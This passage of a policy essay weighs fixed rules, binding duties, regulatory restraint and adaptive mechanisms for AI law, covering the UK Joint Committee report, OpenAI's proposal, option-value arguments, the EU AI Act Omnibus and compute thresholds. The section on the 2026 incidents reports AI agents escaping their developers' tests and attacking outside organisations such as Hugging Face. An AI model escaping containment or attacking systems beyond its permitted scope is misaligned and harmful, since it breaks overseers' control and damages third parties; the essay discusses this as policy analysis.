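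Kaplow points out that a law's simplicity is a separate matter from when its content is decided. A speed limit is crude because it is simple, and lawmakers could make it vary with the weather and the type of road. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, again treated precision separately from the choice between rules and standards. A common complaint about fixed rules is that they catch harmless conduct and miss dangerous conduct. For compute thresholds, this is therefore mostly an objection to relying on one crude number. Lawmakers could set a threshold in advance that also took account of test results and the number of users, although companies would find it harder to apply.

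### Who wants binding duties now

Civil society groups have been among the most consistent supporters of binding rules. European digital-rights groups opposed reopening the EU AI Act because legislators could then weaken or postpone duties they had already agreed. In Britain, Privacy International, in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, accuses the government of missing numerous opportunities over nearly a decade to adopt a "robust and legally binding instrument", while continuing to promote AI despite earlier failures of government IT projects.

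The inquiry to which Privacy International gave evidence led to the most detailed British proposal so far. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from several parties and both Houses of Parliament, took more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings before publishing *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. The report describes prisons that profile inmates in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and employers whose software flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause.

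The committee's main complaint is that British law puts responsibility in the wrong place. The law applies mostly when an organisation uses an AI system, and large developers can pass liability on to these customers, who often know less about the system and have less power to fix it. The committee also objects, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, that regulators cannot test a system before its release or stop the release if they find the risk unacceptable.

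It therefore wants an AI Bill and a single independent regulator. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* sets out the main recommendations:

- The law would ban some uses outright, including subliminal techniques and software that infers people's emotions. It would also ban the development of very powerful AI that might escape effective human control.
- Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone supplied or used them.
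- Everyone in the supply chain would have to take precautions in proportion to their role and the seriousness of the risk.
- Developers of powerful models would have to submit new ones to the AI Security Institute, which would gain a statutory basis.
- The regulator could withdraw a product from the market and order a remedy for an individual who could not afford to go to court.

These duties would all be binding, but lawmakers would not settle all of them in advance. The committee would ban "inappropriate" profiling, for example, but define "inappropriate" through a public consultation. Much of the detail would also go into codes of practice. This makes the proposal easier to update but gives companies less of the certainty that advocates of fixed rules promise.

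Not everyone who gave evidence thought Britain needed a new law. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". The law firm Brabners warned in *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026) that one regulator for every sector might lack the specialist knowledge to understand how hospitals and law firms use AI.

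Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reported in November that the government, in its reply to the committee, did not commit to an AI Bill, a statutory regulator or a statutory basis for the institute. Around the same time, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI's future must be "shaped by elected governments serving the public". But he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered to have the institute evaluate their models, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, so the companies remained free to refuse.

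### A developer's proposal

OpenAI has also asked for binding duties. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) states that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments" and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. It proposes requiring the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the American testing institute, before public release. Large developers would also have to hire an independent auditor every year, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, and would face penalties for not complying.

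The compulsory evaluation is a process rule. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release, and the developer would publish the findings and explain its response. The requirement would start only when CAISI had enough staff and equipment. If CAISI then missed a legal deadline, even because it was short of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. An underfunded CAISI would therefore not delay releases, which protects companies from bureaucratic failure but gives them little reason to want CAISI to be well funded.

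OpenAI has a commercial interest in its proposal. The federal law would override state laws on the same frontier risks, so the company would face one set of requirements instead of many. Federal agencies would also have to avoid frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, which would favour companies able to obtain one. Critics of regulation often suspect that large firms support rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. OpenAI says that its proposal should apply only to the most capable systems and should not lock in today's industry structure.

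The timing also mattered. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's annotated guide to OpenAI's paper, points out that the company published it the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Congress was also considering a 269-page draft bill, and Zvi (2026), in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, reported that people were already arguing about how far it would override state law.

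OpenAI's self-interest does not make its proposal wrong. The company would have to submit its own models for testing, and even a test without a veto could embarrass a developer that ignored the result. But legislators can accept the compulsory test without the rest of the proposal. For instance, they could let CAISI block releases or let states keep stricter laws.

### Can a rule written around harm stay current?

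The main objection to fixed rules, which follows from the pacing problem, is that they tie the law to outdated technology. Ludlam and colleagues add that AI products keep changing after release. Advocates of fixed rules reply that lawmakers can define a duty by the harm it is meant to prevent, without mentioning the technology that causes it.

Holmes (2025), in *AI Regulation Report*, illustrated the case for a British AI law with a recent graduate who applies for suitable jobs but never gets an interview. The graduate fears that automated shortlisting is discriminatory but does not know how to appeal.

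Britain's Equality Act of 2010 already covers this harm. Employers may not use a selection practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage, for example, unless they can show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. This rule applies whether the selection is done by a manager reading CVs, a simple keyword filter or a language model, so its wording still works even though the technology has changed greatly. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and software shortlists 100 of the men (20%) and 60 of the women (12%). That difference is evidence of a disadvantage, whatever software produced it.

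But the graduate sees only her own rejection. She may not know that the employer used AI, and she does not have the figures for everyone else. British law shifts the burden of proof to the employer only after she has shown facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination, and those facts are mostly in the employer's records. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026) therefore recommended a "reverse burden of proof" and compulsory bias assessments for high-risk systems. Victims need process rules like these to use a duty defined by harm. Regulators also need enough money to enforce it, and British regulators told the committee in February 2026 that they needed more.

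The duty is also open-ended, since a tribunal decides afterwards what was proportionate. By Kaplow's reasoning, this is expensive when thousands of employers have to ask the same question. Lawmakers could reduce the cost by setting a numerical threshold for outcomes. American federal guidelines from 1978 generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women's rate in the example is only three-fifths of the men's, so the software would fail this test. The guideline predates modern AI by decades but still works because it is based on the number of people selected.

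The number works less well for small employers. If ten men and ten women apply, and the employer shortlists three men and two women, the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. Shortlisting one more woman would make the rates equal. A sensible rule would therefore need a minimum number of applicants or a statistical test, but neither would have to change each time the software changed.

Frontier models are harder to govern this way. A ban on releasing any model that gives novices meaningful help with a biological weapon is also written around harm, and its wording could last for decades. An employer can correct biased software and compensate the people it rejected, but nobody can undo a pandemic, so a regulator has to judge the model by tests before release. Those tests depend on what current models can do and how people use them, so they would need frequent revision even if the ban never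 changed.

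## The case for restraint

Advocates of restraint think the other two camps are moving too fast. They want governments to enforce existing laws against AI companies and pass new ones only when the existing ones don't cover a specific harm. Many also object to compulsory audits and disclosures because they expect these to produce more paperwork than knowledge.

### The option to wait

Will Rinehart, an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, accepts that technology moves faster than law but denies that governments should rush to close the gap. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) borrows the idea of a real option from finance. A real option is a company's right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. For example, a firm that owns a building plot can build a factory now or wait a year to see whether its product sells. If it builds now and sales disappoint, it cannot get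 its money back. The right to wait therefore has value, and the firm gives it up by building.

Rinehart argues that a legislature is in the same position. A new law's benefits should outweigh both its direct costs and the flexibility lawmakers lose by passing it. This reasoning depends on waiting to bring useful information and on the law being hard to reverse, since a legislature that could repeal a bad law the next week would lose little by trying it.

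Rinehart says little about why laws are hard to reverse, but two law scholars, Dickinson and Frazier (2025), argue at length in the Lawfare essay *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that statutes are "sticky". Companies reorganise their business around a new law, and the people who earn a living from compliance gain an interest in keeping it. Compliance also takes investment that might have funded experiments, and repealing the law later cannot recover the products that nobody developed. On this view, laws become entrenched much as Collingridge said technologies do.

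One example is a Californian flammability rule for furniture, which in effect became a national standard. Manufacturers met it by using flame retardants whose possible toxicity became clear only later. California introduced the rule in 1975 and did not replace it until 2013. Some laws change faster. The European Union, for example, has already postponed parts of its AI Act.

Dickinson and Frazier apply the same criticism to process rules. If a government demands technical assessments but employs nobody who can evaluate them, it gets only the appearance of oversight. They compare this to American environmental impact statements, which can cost $250,000 to $2 million each, although federal auditors found little information on whether the statements are worth it. But a shortage of experts is as much a reason to hire some as to drop the duty. Dickinson and Frazier partly concede this by suggesting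 that any new law should take effect only once the agency can enforce it, and expire unless legislators renew it. They doubt that politicians will write such laws, since voters reward visible action over patience.

### How new must the danger be?

Martin Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) wants lawmakers to depart from existing software rules only when they understand AI's marginal risk. In the 2024 academic statement, "marginal risk" covered any added danger. Casado uses it more strictly to mean a new class of risk that requires "a paradigmatic shift in policy", as when internet worms appeared and the countries most reliant on computers became the most vulnerable.

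He pointed to earlier false alarms. Many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in 2019, yet far more powerful models had since been on the market for years and, in his view, had minimal effect on security threats. Others feared that deepfakes would distort the 2024 presidential election, but he had seen no meaningful examples.

These mistakes are a good reason to discount the next warning, but they are weak evidence about how dangerous a much more capable model would be. Casado's test would also miss a familiar harm that grew much larger. If AI let ten times as many criminals commit ordinary fraud, the police might be unable to cope even though no new class of risk would exist.

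The Trump administration's case for restraint relies more on international competition. *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) treats technological dominance as a national security imperative, and its first policy heading is about removing "Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". Federal agencies were to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and states with burdensome laws could lose AI-related federal funding, as TIME reported. The plan, as quoted by Construction Dive, calls AI too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

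The words "at this early stage" suggest that stricter rules might come later, as in Rinehart's argument. But the argument from competition, that the United States must avoid burdens because rivals are close behind, will still apply when the industry is mature. The plan did support some evidence-gathering, giving CAISI the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks.

### Relying on existing law

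Under a policy of restraint, AI companies would still be subject to existing law. In *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists* (2025), Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI. State legislators nevertheless introduced 636 AI bills in 2024. He would prefer states to follow Massachusetts, whose attorney general announced that the state's existing powers covered AI systems.

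He cites two federal cases as proof that this works. The Justice Department took action against Meta over software that delivered housing adverts in a discriminatory way, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over an unfair algorithm. Neither agency needed an AI statute. However, both cases ended in settlements, which give other companies less guidance than a court ruling would.

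Dickinson and Frazier put more trust in the common law, the body of law that judges develop case by case. A company that culpably publishes a damaging falsehood can be liable for defamation even if a language model wrote it. If an autonomous machine injures someone, a court can ask whether its design was defective or its operator was careless. When the victim cannot explain what went wrong inside a complex machine, judges can sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself. Lawsuits also reveal facts about failures that no legislator could have predicted, though only after someone has been harmed.

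Advocates of restraint also disagree about the courts. In Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, Dean Ball opposes "literally almost all AI regulation" and especially dislikes the idea of judges and juries second-guessing how companies design their algorithms. He expects existing law to settle most everyday problems but complains that much of it is confusing or outdated. Someone who shares his view would want to cut back some of the law that Dickinson and Frazier rely on.

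Andreessen Horowitz's own programme is more cautious. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, the firm asks the Justice Department and other agencies to map how their powers apply to AI and to recommend targeted fixes for any gaps. The White House took a similar position in its national framework of March 2026. According to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that welcomed this part of the framework, it opposed a new federal rulemaking body and left oversight to the existing agencies in each sector.

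Critics answer that relying on old laws causes more problems as technology changes. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare this to the hasty patches that programmers make to meet a deadline, each of which makes the next change harder. They argue that Congress never dealt with the problems of search engines, app stores and data brokers, all of which AI companies now build on. They want a new expert agency. Rinehart warns against one because he fears that unelected officials would define vague terms such as "ethical AI" as they pleased.

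### Which is harder to undo?

Economists developed the idea of option value partly as an argument for protecting nature. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. A government that preserves a wild valley can still build there later, but building destroys the valley permanently. Arrow and Fisher showed that if the government expects to learn more about the valley's value, it should be more reluctant to build than the average costs and benefits suggest. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, finding that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose irreversible projects too often.

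Rinehart treats the new law as the irreversible project. But the release of a dangerous model could also be irreversible, in which case option value is a reason to act early. Robert Pindyck (2007) described the same conflict in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*. A factory cannot recover what it spends on pollution controls, which favours waiting, but some pollution stays in the environment for centuries, which favours acting now. Theory alone cannot settle which consideration is stronger.

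An example with invented figures shows how the answer changes. Suppose an AI system has a 0.2 probability of being dangerous, and lawmakers will find out in a year. During that year, a rule does 2 units of harm, and a dangerous system without a rule does 10. If the rule cannot be repealed, an unnecessary one will do another 20 units of harm in later years. If the damage from a dangerous system cannot be repaired, the system will do another 90, whatever lawmakers do afterwards.

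| What is irreversible | Expected cost of a rule now | Expected cost of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| The rule | 2 + (0.8 × 20) = 18 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| The damage | 2 | 0.2 × (10 + 90) = 20 |
| Both | 2 + (0.8 × 20) = 18 | 0.2 × (10 + 90) = 20 |

(The table leaves out the later cost of a rule that proves necessary, because lawmakers pay it either way.)

When neither is irreversible, the two choices have equal downsides. Rinehart's argument is strongest in the second row. Biased hiring software may belong there, but a model that helps someone start a pandemic belongs in one of the last two rows.

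When both are irreversible, the choice is close and depends on the probability of danger. Above about 18%, a rule now has the lower expected loss, and below that, waiting does. Advocates of restraint usually think the chance of catastrophe is far smaller than 18%. At 1%, the expected loss is 1 unit from waiting and almost 22 from the rule. But their opponents usually think the damage would be far larger. If the lasting harm were 9,000 units instead of 90, the expected loss from waiting would be about 90 even at 1%.

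Making a law easier to repeal, for example by giving it an expiry date, also weakens the case for restraint. Suppose the expiry date cuts the chance that an unnecessary rule survives from 100% to 25%. With the original figures, the cost of a rule falls from 18 to 6, and the probability needed to justify it falls from 18% to about 7%.

The example assumes that lawmakers learn the truth simply by waiting. If they learn nothing, waiting only postpones the same decision. The prospect of better information also does not always call for more caution today. *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich, 2000) showed that whether it does depends on people's attitudes to risk, partly because someone who expects to know more soon can also expect to respond better.

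### Waiting is also a decision

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser's point that inaction is itself a decision applies to Rinehart, who does not really dispute it. He quotes the economists Bronwyn Hall and Beethika Khan, who describe the choice as one between "adopting now or deferring the decision until later". But he argues that a government that defers is still protected by its existing powers and can use them while it learns. Dickinson and Frazier add that slowness can be a virtue when the alternative is to lock in a mistake.

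In *Radical Optionality*, an essay that the Institute for Law & AI published in April 2026, Winter and Bullock agree that governments should avoid overregulation for now. But they argue that governments should prepare early, because keeping options open is only useful if governments can exercise them. Governments take years to hire experts and build secure ways of handling information, and if they start only when the danger is unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". Winter and Bullock want reporting duties, whistleblower protection, legal definitions that officials can update, and the capacity to test models before release.

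They expect the burden on companies to be negligible because taxpayers would bear most of the cost. That seems plausible for hiring experts but optimistic for the compulsory testing they also consider. Still, their proposal is hard to reject on Rinehart's reasoning, since a reporting duty is easier to undo than a ban and produces the information he wants to wait for. He even writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". Officials can detect little without tests and incident reports, and detection helps only if they still have time to respond.

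Without a statute, the executive branch may also improvise. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and that informal negotiations ended the restrictions within weeks. *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (R Street Institute, 2026) reports that Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute objected to this "escalation of government intervention". Ramzanali and Lenhart would replace such orders with legislation, while advocates of restraint would rather the government stopped issuing them. But frightened officials may keep doing so, and a company could then face less predictable interference than under a statute.

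### After the incidents of 2026

Rinehart, Casado, and Dickinson and Frazier wrote these essays before the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped from their developers' tests and attacked outside organisations, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Other advocates of restraint have since written about the incidents, and most have kept their position.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had called for meaningful penalties for AI cyberattacks. But in a September interview quoted in Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026), he said of new regulation, "I'm not even sure that we need to reinvent the wheel". He thought governments should adapt and enforce their existing laws on cyberattacks. His view carries some weight because his company was the victim of such an attack, although it also hosts open models and so has reason to fear new rules on them. Existing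 law may be less suitable than he suggests. The main American hacking statute generally requires someone to have gained access knowingly or intentionally, which is hard to prove against a developer that did not know its agents had escaped.

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own if their models frightened them. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that they already faced "massive product-liability exposure" and that customers punish unpredictable models. He suspected them of wanting regulation to hold back competitors. However, product liability mainly concerns products a company has supplied to others, and customers can punish only the models they use. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*,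 point out that the models in these incidents had not been released. They therefore want legal safeguards for research and testing. a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* takes the opposite view, that lawmakers should regulate harmful uses and leave development alone for now.

Mark Dalton's *Containment Failure* (R Street Institute, 2026) is the most detailed defence of restraint since the incidents, which he describes as ordinary security failures. OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. According to the company's own analysis, a breakout would have been more than 100 times less likely with the software and instructions of its public ChatGPT product. Dalton concludes that developers need better engineering and more security staff, and that new oversight bodies would not help.

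Dalton's diagnosis may well be right, but it does not rule out regulation. If the precautions were well understood and a leading developer still failed to take them, a law could require them. Dalton has to show that developers will now take them voluntarily, and his evidence is that the market has started to offer suitable products.

R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) also criticises the strictest response to the incidents, a bill that would pause advanced AI development indefinitely, create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. The paper's objections are strong against that bill but much weaker against a duty to report escapes.

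The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has changed its position only slightly, if at all, since the July attack. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, favours "light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns". Before the attack, Londono warned against rigid rules but also said that a light touch did not mean doing nothing.

Anyone who wants to wait for evidence needs to say what evidence would end the wait. Casado's test comes closest to doing this, but people can apply it to the July attack and reach opposite conclusions. Dalton saw the attack as a familiar failure of containment. Someone else could see a new class of risk, because software chose a target and broke into it without any human attacker. Casado's essay does not explain how to decide between these two views.

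## Can rules be built to change with the evidence?

Much of the case for restraint depends on laws being hard to reverse. Lawmakers have six main ways to make laws easier to revise, which differ in who has to act before a rule changes and what happens if nobody does.

### Ways to revise a rule

A review clause requires officials to re-examine a law by a certain date. Under the EU AI Act, for example, the European Commission, the EU's executive, must consider every year whether the Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing. The Commission reports its findings to the legislators, but if they ignore the report, the old rule stays in force.

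A law with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless legislators renew it. Dickinson and Frazier like sunset clauses because they force a law's supporters to defend it again. But deadlock can cause a useful law to expire. In 2020 an American surveillance power lapsed even though each house of Congress passed a version of a bill to renew it.

Legislators can also let officials amend the technical parts of a law. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change some lists and numbers by consulting experts and then adopting a "delegated act". The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, or six if they ask for more time. If neither objects, the amendment takes effect. The Commission can add a high-risk use this way, but a new ban requires new legislation.

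With a code of practice, the statute sets a general duty, and a regulator brings companies and other groups together to write down how to meet it. A company that follows the code can point to it as evidence of compliance, and the regulator can have the code rewritten without amending the statute. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels in the AI Act: the legislation, the codes and technical standards that spell it out, and the tests that engineers run on a system. Regulators can learn something at each level, and a faulty test is much easier to replace than a faulty article of the Act.

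In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a new AI system under a regulator's supervision, usually before selling it. The company learns what the law requires, and the regulator learns where the law is unclear or unworkable. One company's experience is rarely enough to change a law, so other bodies have to collect the results and pass them to the Commission. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues also defend a certain amount of legal uncertainty, because companies, auditors and regulators need room to work out what an abstract requirement means in practice. If officials settle the details too early, they lose the chance to learn from the experiments. However, companies paying lawyers to interpret unclear duties may not think the benefit justifies the expense.

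A trigger ties a specific finding to a specific response. Suppose a law states that if a model completes more than half of 50 simulated cyberattacks, its developer may offer it only to vetted customers. Nobody has to argue for a new rule when the result comes in, which removes much of the delay that worried Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser. But lawmakers have to specify the test precisely. A model that completes 55% of such attacks on average would still complete 25 or fewer in nearly 30% of tests, and its developer would avoid the restriction. If the developer could run the test three times and submit the lowest score, the chance of avoiding it would be almost two in three. The law therefore has to set the number of test runs as well as the threshold, and somebody has to keep the 50 attacks up to date.

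### How often governments follow through

Presidents Jimmy Carter, Ronald Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton each told American agencies to review their existing regulations. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) searched for programmes that had committed in advance to revisiting a rule and that also gathered new evidence for the review. Of 32 candidates, mostly in health, safety and the environment, five met both criteria.

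McCray and colleagues dropped more than half of the candidates because they could not confirm that a review had happened or had led to substantive change. Six of these were official promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the team could not confirm that any agency had kept one. Some other programmes changed rules without studying their effects. The federal road-safety agency published a series of studies of how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no rule that had changed as a result.

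McCray and colleagues found many of their cases by asking lawyers and officials, so five out of 32 is not a reliable estimate of the success rate. They also looked mainly at American federal agencies. Even so, their survey is a good reason not to treat a review clause as proof that a review will follow.

Their best example is air pollution. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on six pollutants every five years. EPA staff summarise the latest research, and outside scientists check the summary before policy officials consider whether to change the limit. The agency often missed its deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued, but it completed reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some limits and relaxing others. Its rule on airborne particles originally covered all visible soot. As studies showed that smaller particles did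 more harm, the EPA moved the limit to particles under 10 micrometres and later to those under 2.5. Congress helped by funding a ten-year research programme timed to inform the reviews.

This is close to what advocates of gathering evidence want for AI, and it shows that a government can run such a system. It also shows that even a well-designed system can be slow. A five-year cycle that runs late is tolerable for soot, but several generations of frontier models would be released and replaced within one cycle.

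McCray and colleagues suggest several reasons why planned revision is rare. Officials find it awkward to enforce a rule they may soon soften, and changing course can make an agency look weak. Reviews also use money the agency needs for new rules. Companies may prefer a bad rule they can plan around to one that keeps changing, while campaigners may fear losing a second fight against richer opponents. No agency in the survey had enthusiastically proposed a system for correcting itself, and in the most prominent cases the pressure to create one came from outside.

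In all five programmes, the people who assessed the evidence did not decide whether to change the rule. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates air crashes but does not license aircraft. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on some DC-10s and critics accused the aviation regulator and others of resisting the board's advice. The EU has kept these jobs closer together. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models, reports on how the AI Act is working, and is part of the Commission, which proposes changes to the Act.

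### The AI Act before it became law

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI by use. It would have imposed strict duties on software that screens job applicants but not on spam filters. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme well, because the same model can screen applicants, filter spam and do many other things.

*ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) disputes the common account that ChatGPT took legislators by surprise when it appeared in late 2022. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that pointed out the gap during a public consultation in August 2021. That November Slovenia, which was chairing the Council, suggested that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment, and France developed the idea in 2022. By the end of that year the member states had agreed on some duties for companies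 that provide such models. ChatGPT added urgency, and in June 2023 Parliament proposed a tiered system.

The two sides reached a deal in December 2023. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with lighter duties for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models also have to test them, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack.

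Thibault Schrepel, a law professor at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, sees the same events as a failure. In The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, he argues that the use-based approach "collapsed" when large language models arrived and that legislators had to add a second system. He thinks the finished Act is still too rigid because its reviews come only once a year, delegated acts are slow and often political, and the Commission decides what gets revised.

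The two men largely agree about what happened. Uuk shows that legislators can respond to a new technology while they are still negotiating, which is much easier than amending a law after companies have reorganised themselves around it. But five years passed between his institute's warning and 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the new duties.

But Schrepel underrates what the legislators deliberately left open. They told the AI Office to organise a code of practice for general-purpose models so that the Act would not fix the detailed expectations. Nearly a thousand people and organisations took part, and the code came out on 10 July 2025. More than twenty companies have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Because the code is voluntary, both companies can try to show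 compliance in other ways, which limits how much the EU can achieve by updating it.

Schrepel's own remedy is a set of triggers for revising the Act. The EU would collect machine-readable data on the Act's effects, and would have to revise it if, say, reported incidents or small companies' compliance costs passed a set level. This would make a review harder to avoid. However, many incidents suggest that the law is too weak, while high costs suggest that it is too demanding. If both passed their limits in the same year, legislators would have to revise the Act without knowing whether to tighten or loosen it.

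### Late technical standards and the Omnibus

The AI Act relies on technical standards for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a standard can specify what to measure and how. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply.

In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these technical standards by April 2025. Experts from many countries must agree on each draft, national bodies then comment and vote, and the Commission decides whether to recognise the result. The standards bodies missed the deadline, and the Commission had still not adopted the standards when Deckenbrunnen and colleagues wrote in 2026. Some member states were also late in setting up their national authorities. Companies therefore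 faced duties from 2 August 2026 without official instructions on how to meet them.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the original proposal, the high-risk duties would have started only after the Commission confirmed that technical standards or other compliance tools were available (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Stand-alone systems would then have had six months to comply, and AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, would have had twelve. The latest possible dates were 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

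Parliament and the Council removed the trigger and kept only the latest dates, as the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence* records. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, so the delays are 16 and 12 months. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, had asked for these fixed dates, while SME United, a small-business group, wanted the duties to wait for the technical standards. Fixed dates make planning easier, but the duties can no longer start early if the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027.

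The delay was based on real evidence about the EU's administration. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the Omnibus, attributes the heavier-than-expected burden to late technical standards and national authorities. It does not claim that hiring software turned out to be safer than legislators had thought. Business groups also pressed for more time, while civil society groups opposed the delay. The Commission consulted only briefly and did no separate impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical, although it did estimate the savings for companies.

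The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in some respects. It bans AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The text cites the Act's review clause and the spread of "nudification" apps since the Act was adopted, so here a planned review and evidence of harm led to a tighter rule. The ban also covers a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must match the state of the art, so the duty can become more demanding as techniques improve, without another amendment.

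The Omnibus's other changes are mixed. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) notes that it did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission wanted to remove companies' duty to ensure that their staff understood AI, but the final text reduced it to a duty to support the staff's learning.

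The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, just over eight months after the Commission proposed it, whereas the original Act had taken more than three years. The EU can evidently revise a statute quickly when a deadline is close, which weakens Schrepel's charge of rigidity. His objection to pauses is harder to answer. When the Italian economist Mario Draghi called for a pause in the Act, Schrepel replied that a pause merely delays rigid rules. A pause also delays the evidence, since nobody can see how the high-risk duties work until companies have to obey them. The sandboxes are late too. The Act originally required every member state to have one running by August 2026, but the deadline in the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) is 2 August 2027.

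### A number that goes out of date

If training a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and applies stricter duties to it. Reuel and Undheim asked what happens to such a threshold when algorithms improve. Suppose that a model needs exactly 10^25 FLOP to reach a worrying level of ability when the rule is written, and that the computation needed for the same ability then falls by a factor of three or six each year.

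| Years after the rule | FLOP needed, falling threefold a year | FLOP needed, falling sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

After three years, a developer could reach the worrying level with a twenty-seventh of the original computation at the slower rate, or less than a two-hundredth at the faster one, both far below the threshold. If the original training run cost $50 million, the same ability would then cost about $1.9 million or $230,000, even if the price of computing didn't fall. The rule would then not cover many small developers who could produce a model as dangerous as the ones it was written for.

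A fixed compute threshold also covers models that there is no good reason to regulate. A developer may train a model inefficiently, or mainly for a harmless purpose, and exceed the threshold without producing any dangerous skills. The threshold also falls further behind the frontier as training runs grow. Suppose the largest training run used 5 × 10^25 FLOP when the rule was written, and the largest runs grew fourfold a year. After three years the largest would use 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP, and a model at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would use about 0.3% as much. Its developer would face duties intended for the industry's leaders, even though many other models would offer the same abilities.

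Lawmakers have to keep lowering the number if they want to catch every model with a given dangerous ability, and the rule will then reach more and more small firms and universities. To catch only the most capable models of the day, they have to keep raising it, so a single number can't serve both aims for long.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act. Even if that took only a year, the computation needed would have fallen three- to sixfold by then. Lawmakers could instead write the decline into the rule by dividing the threshold by three every year. But if the computation needed actually fell sixfold a year, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years.

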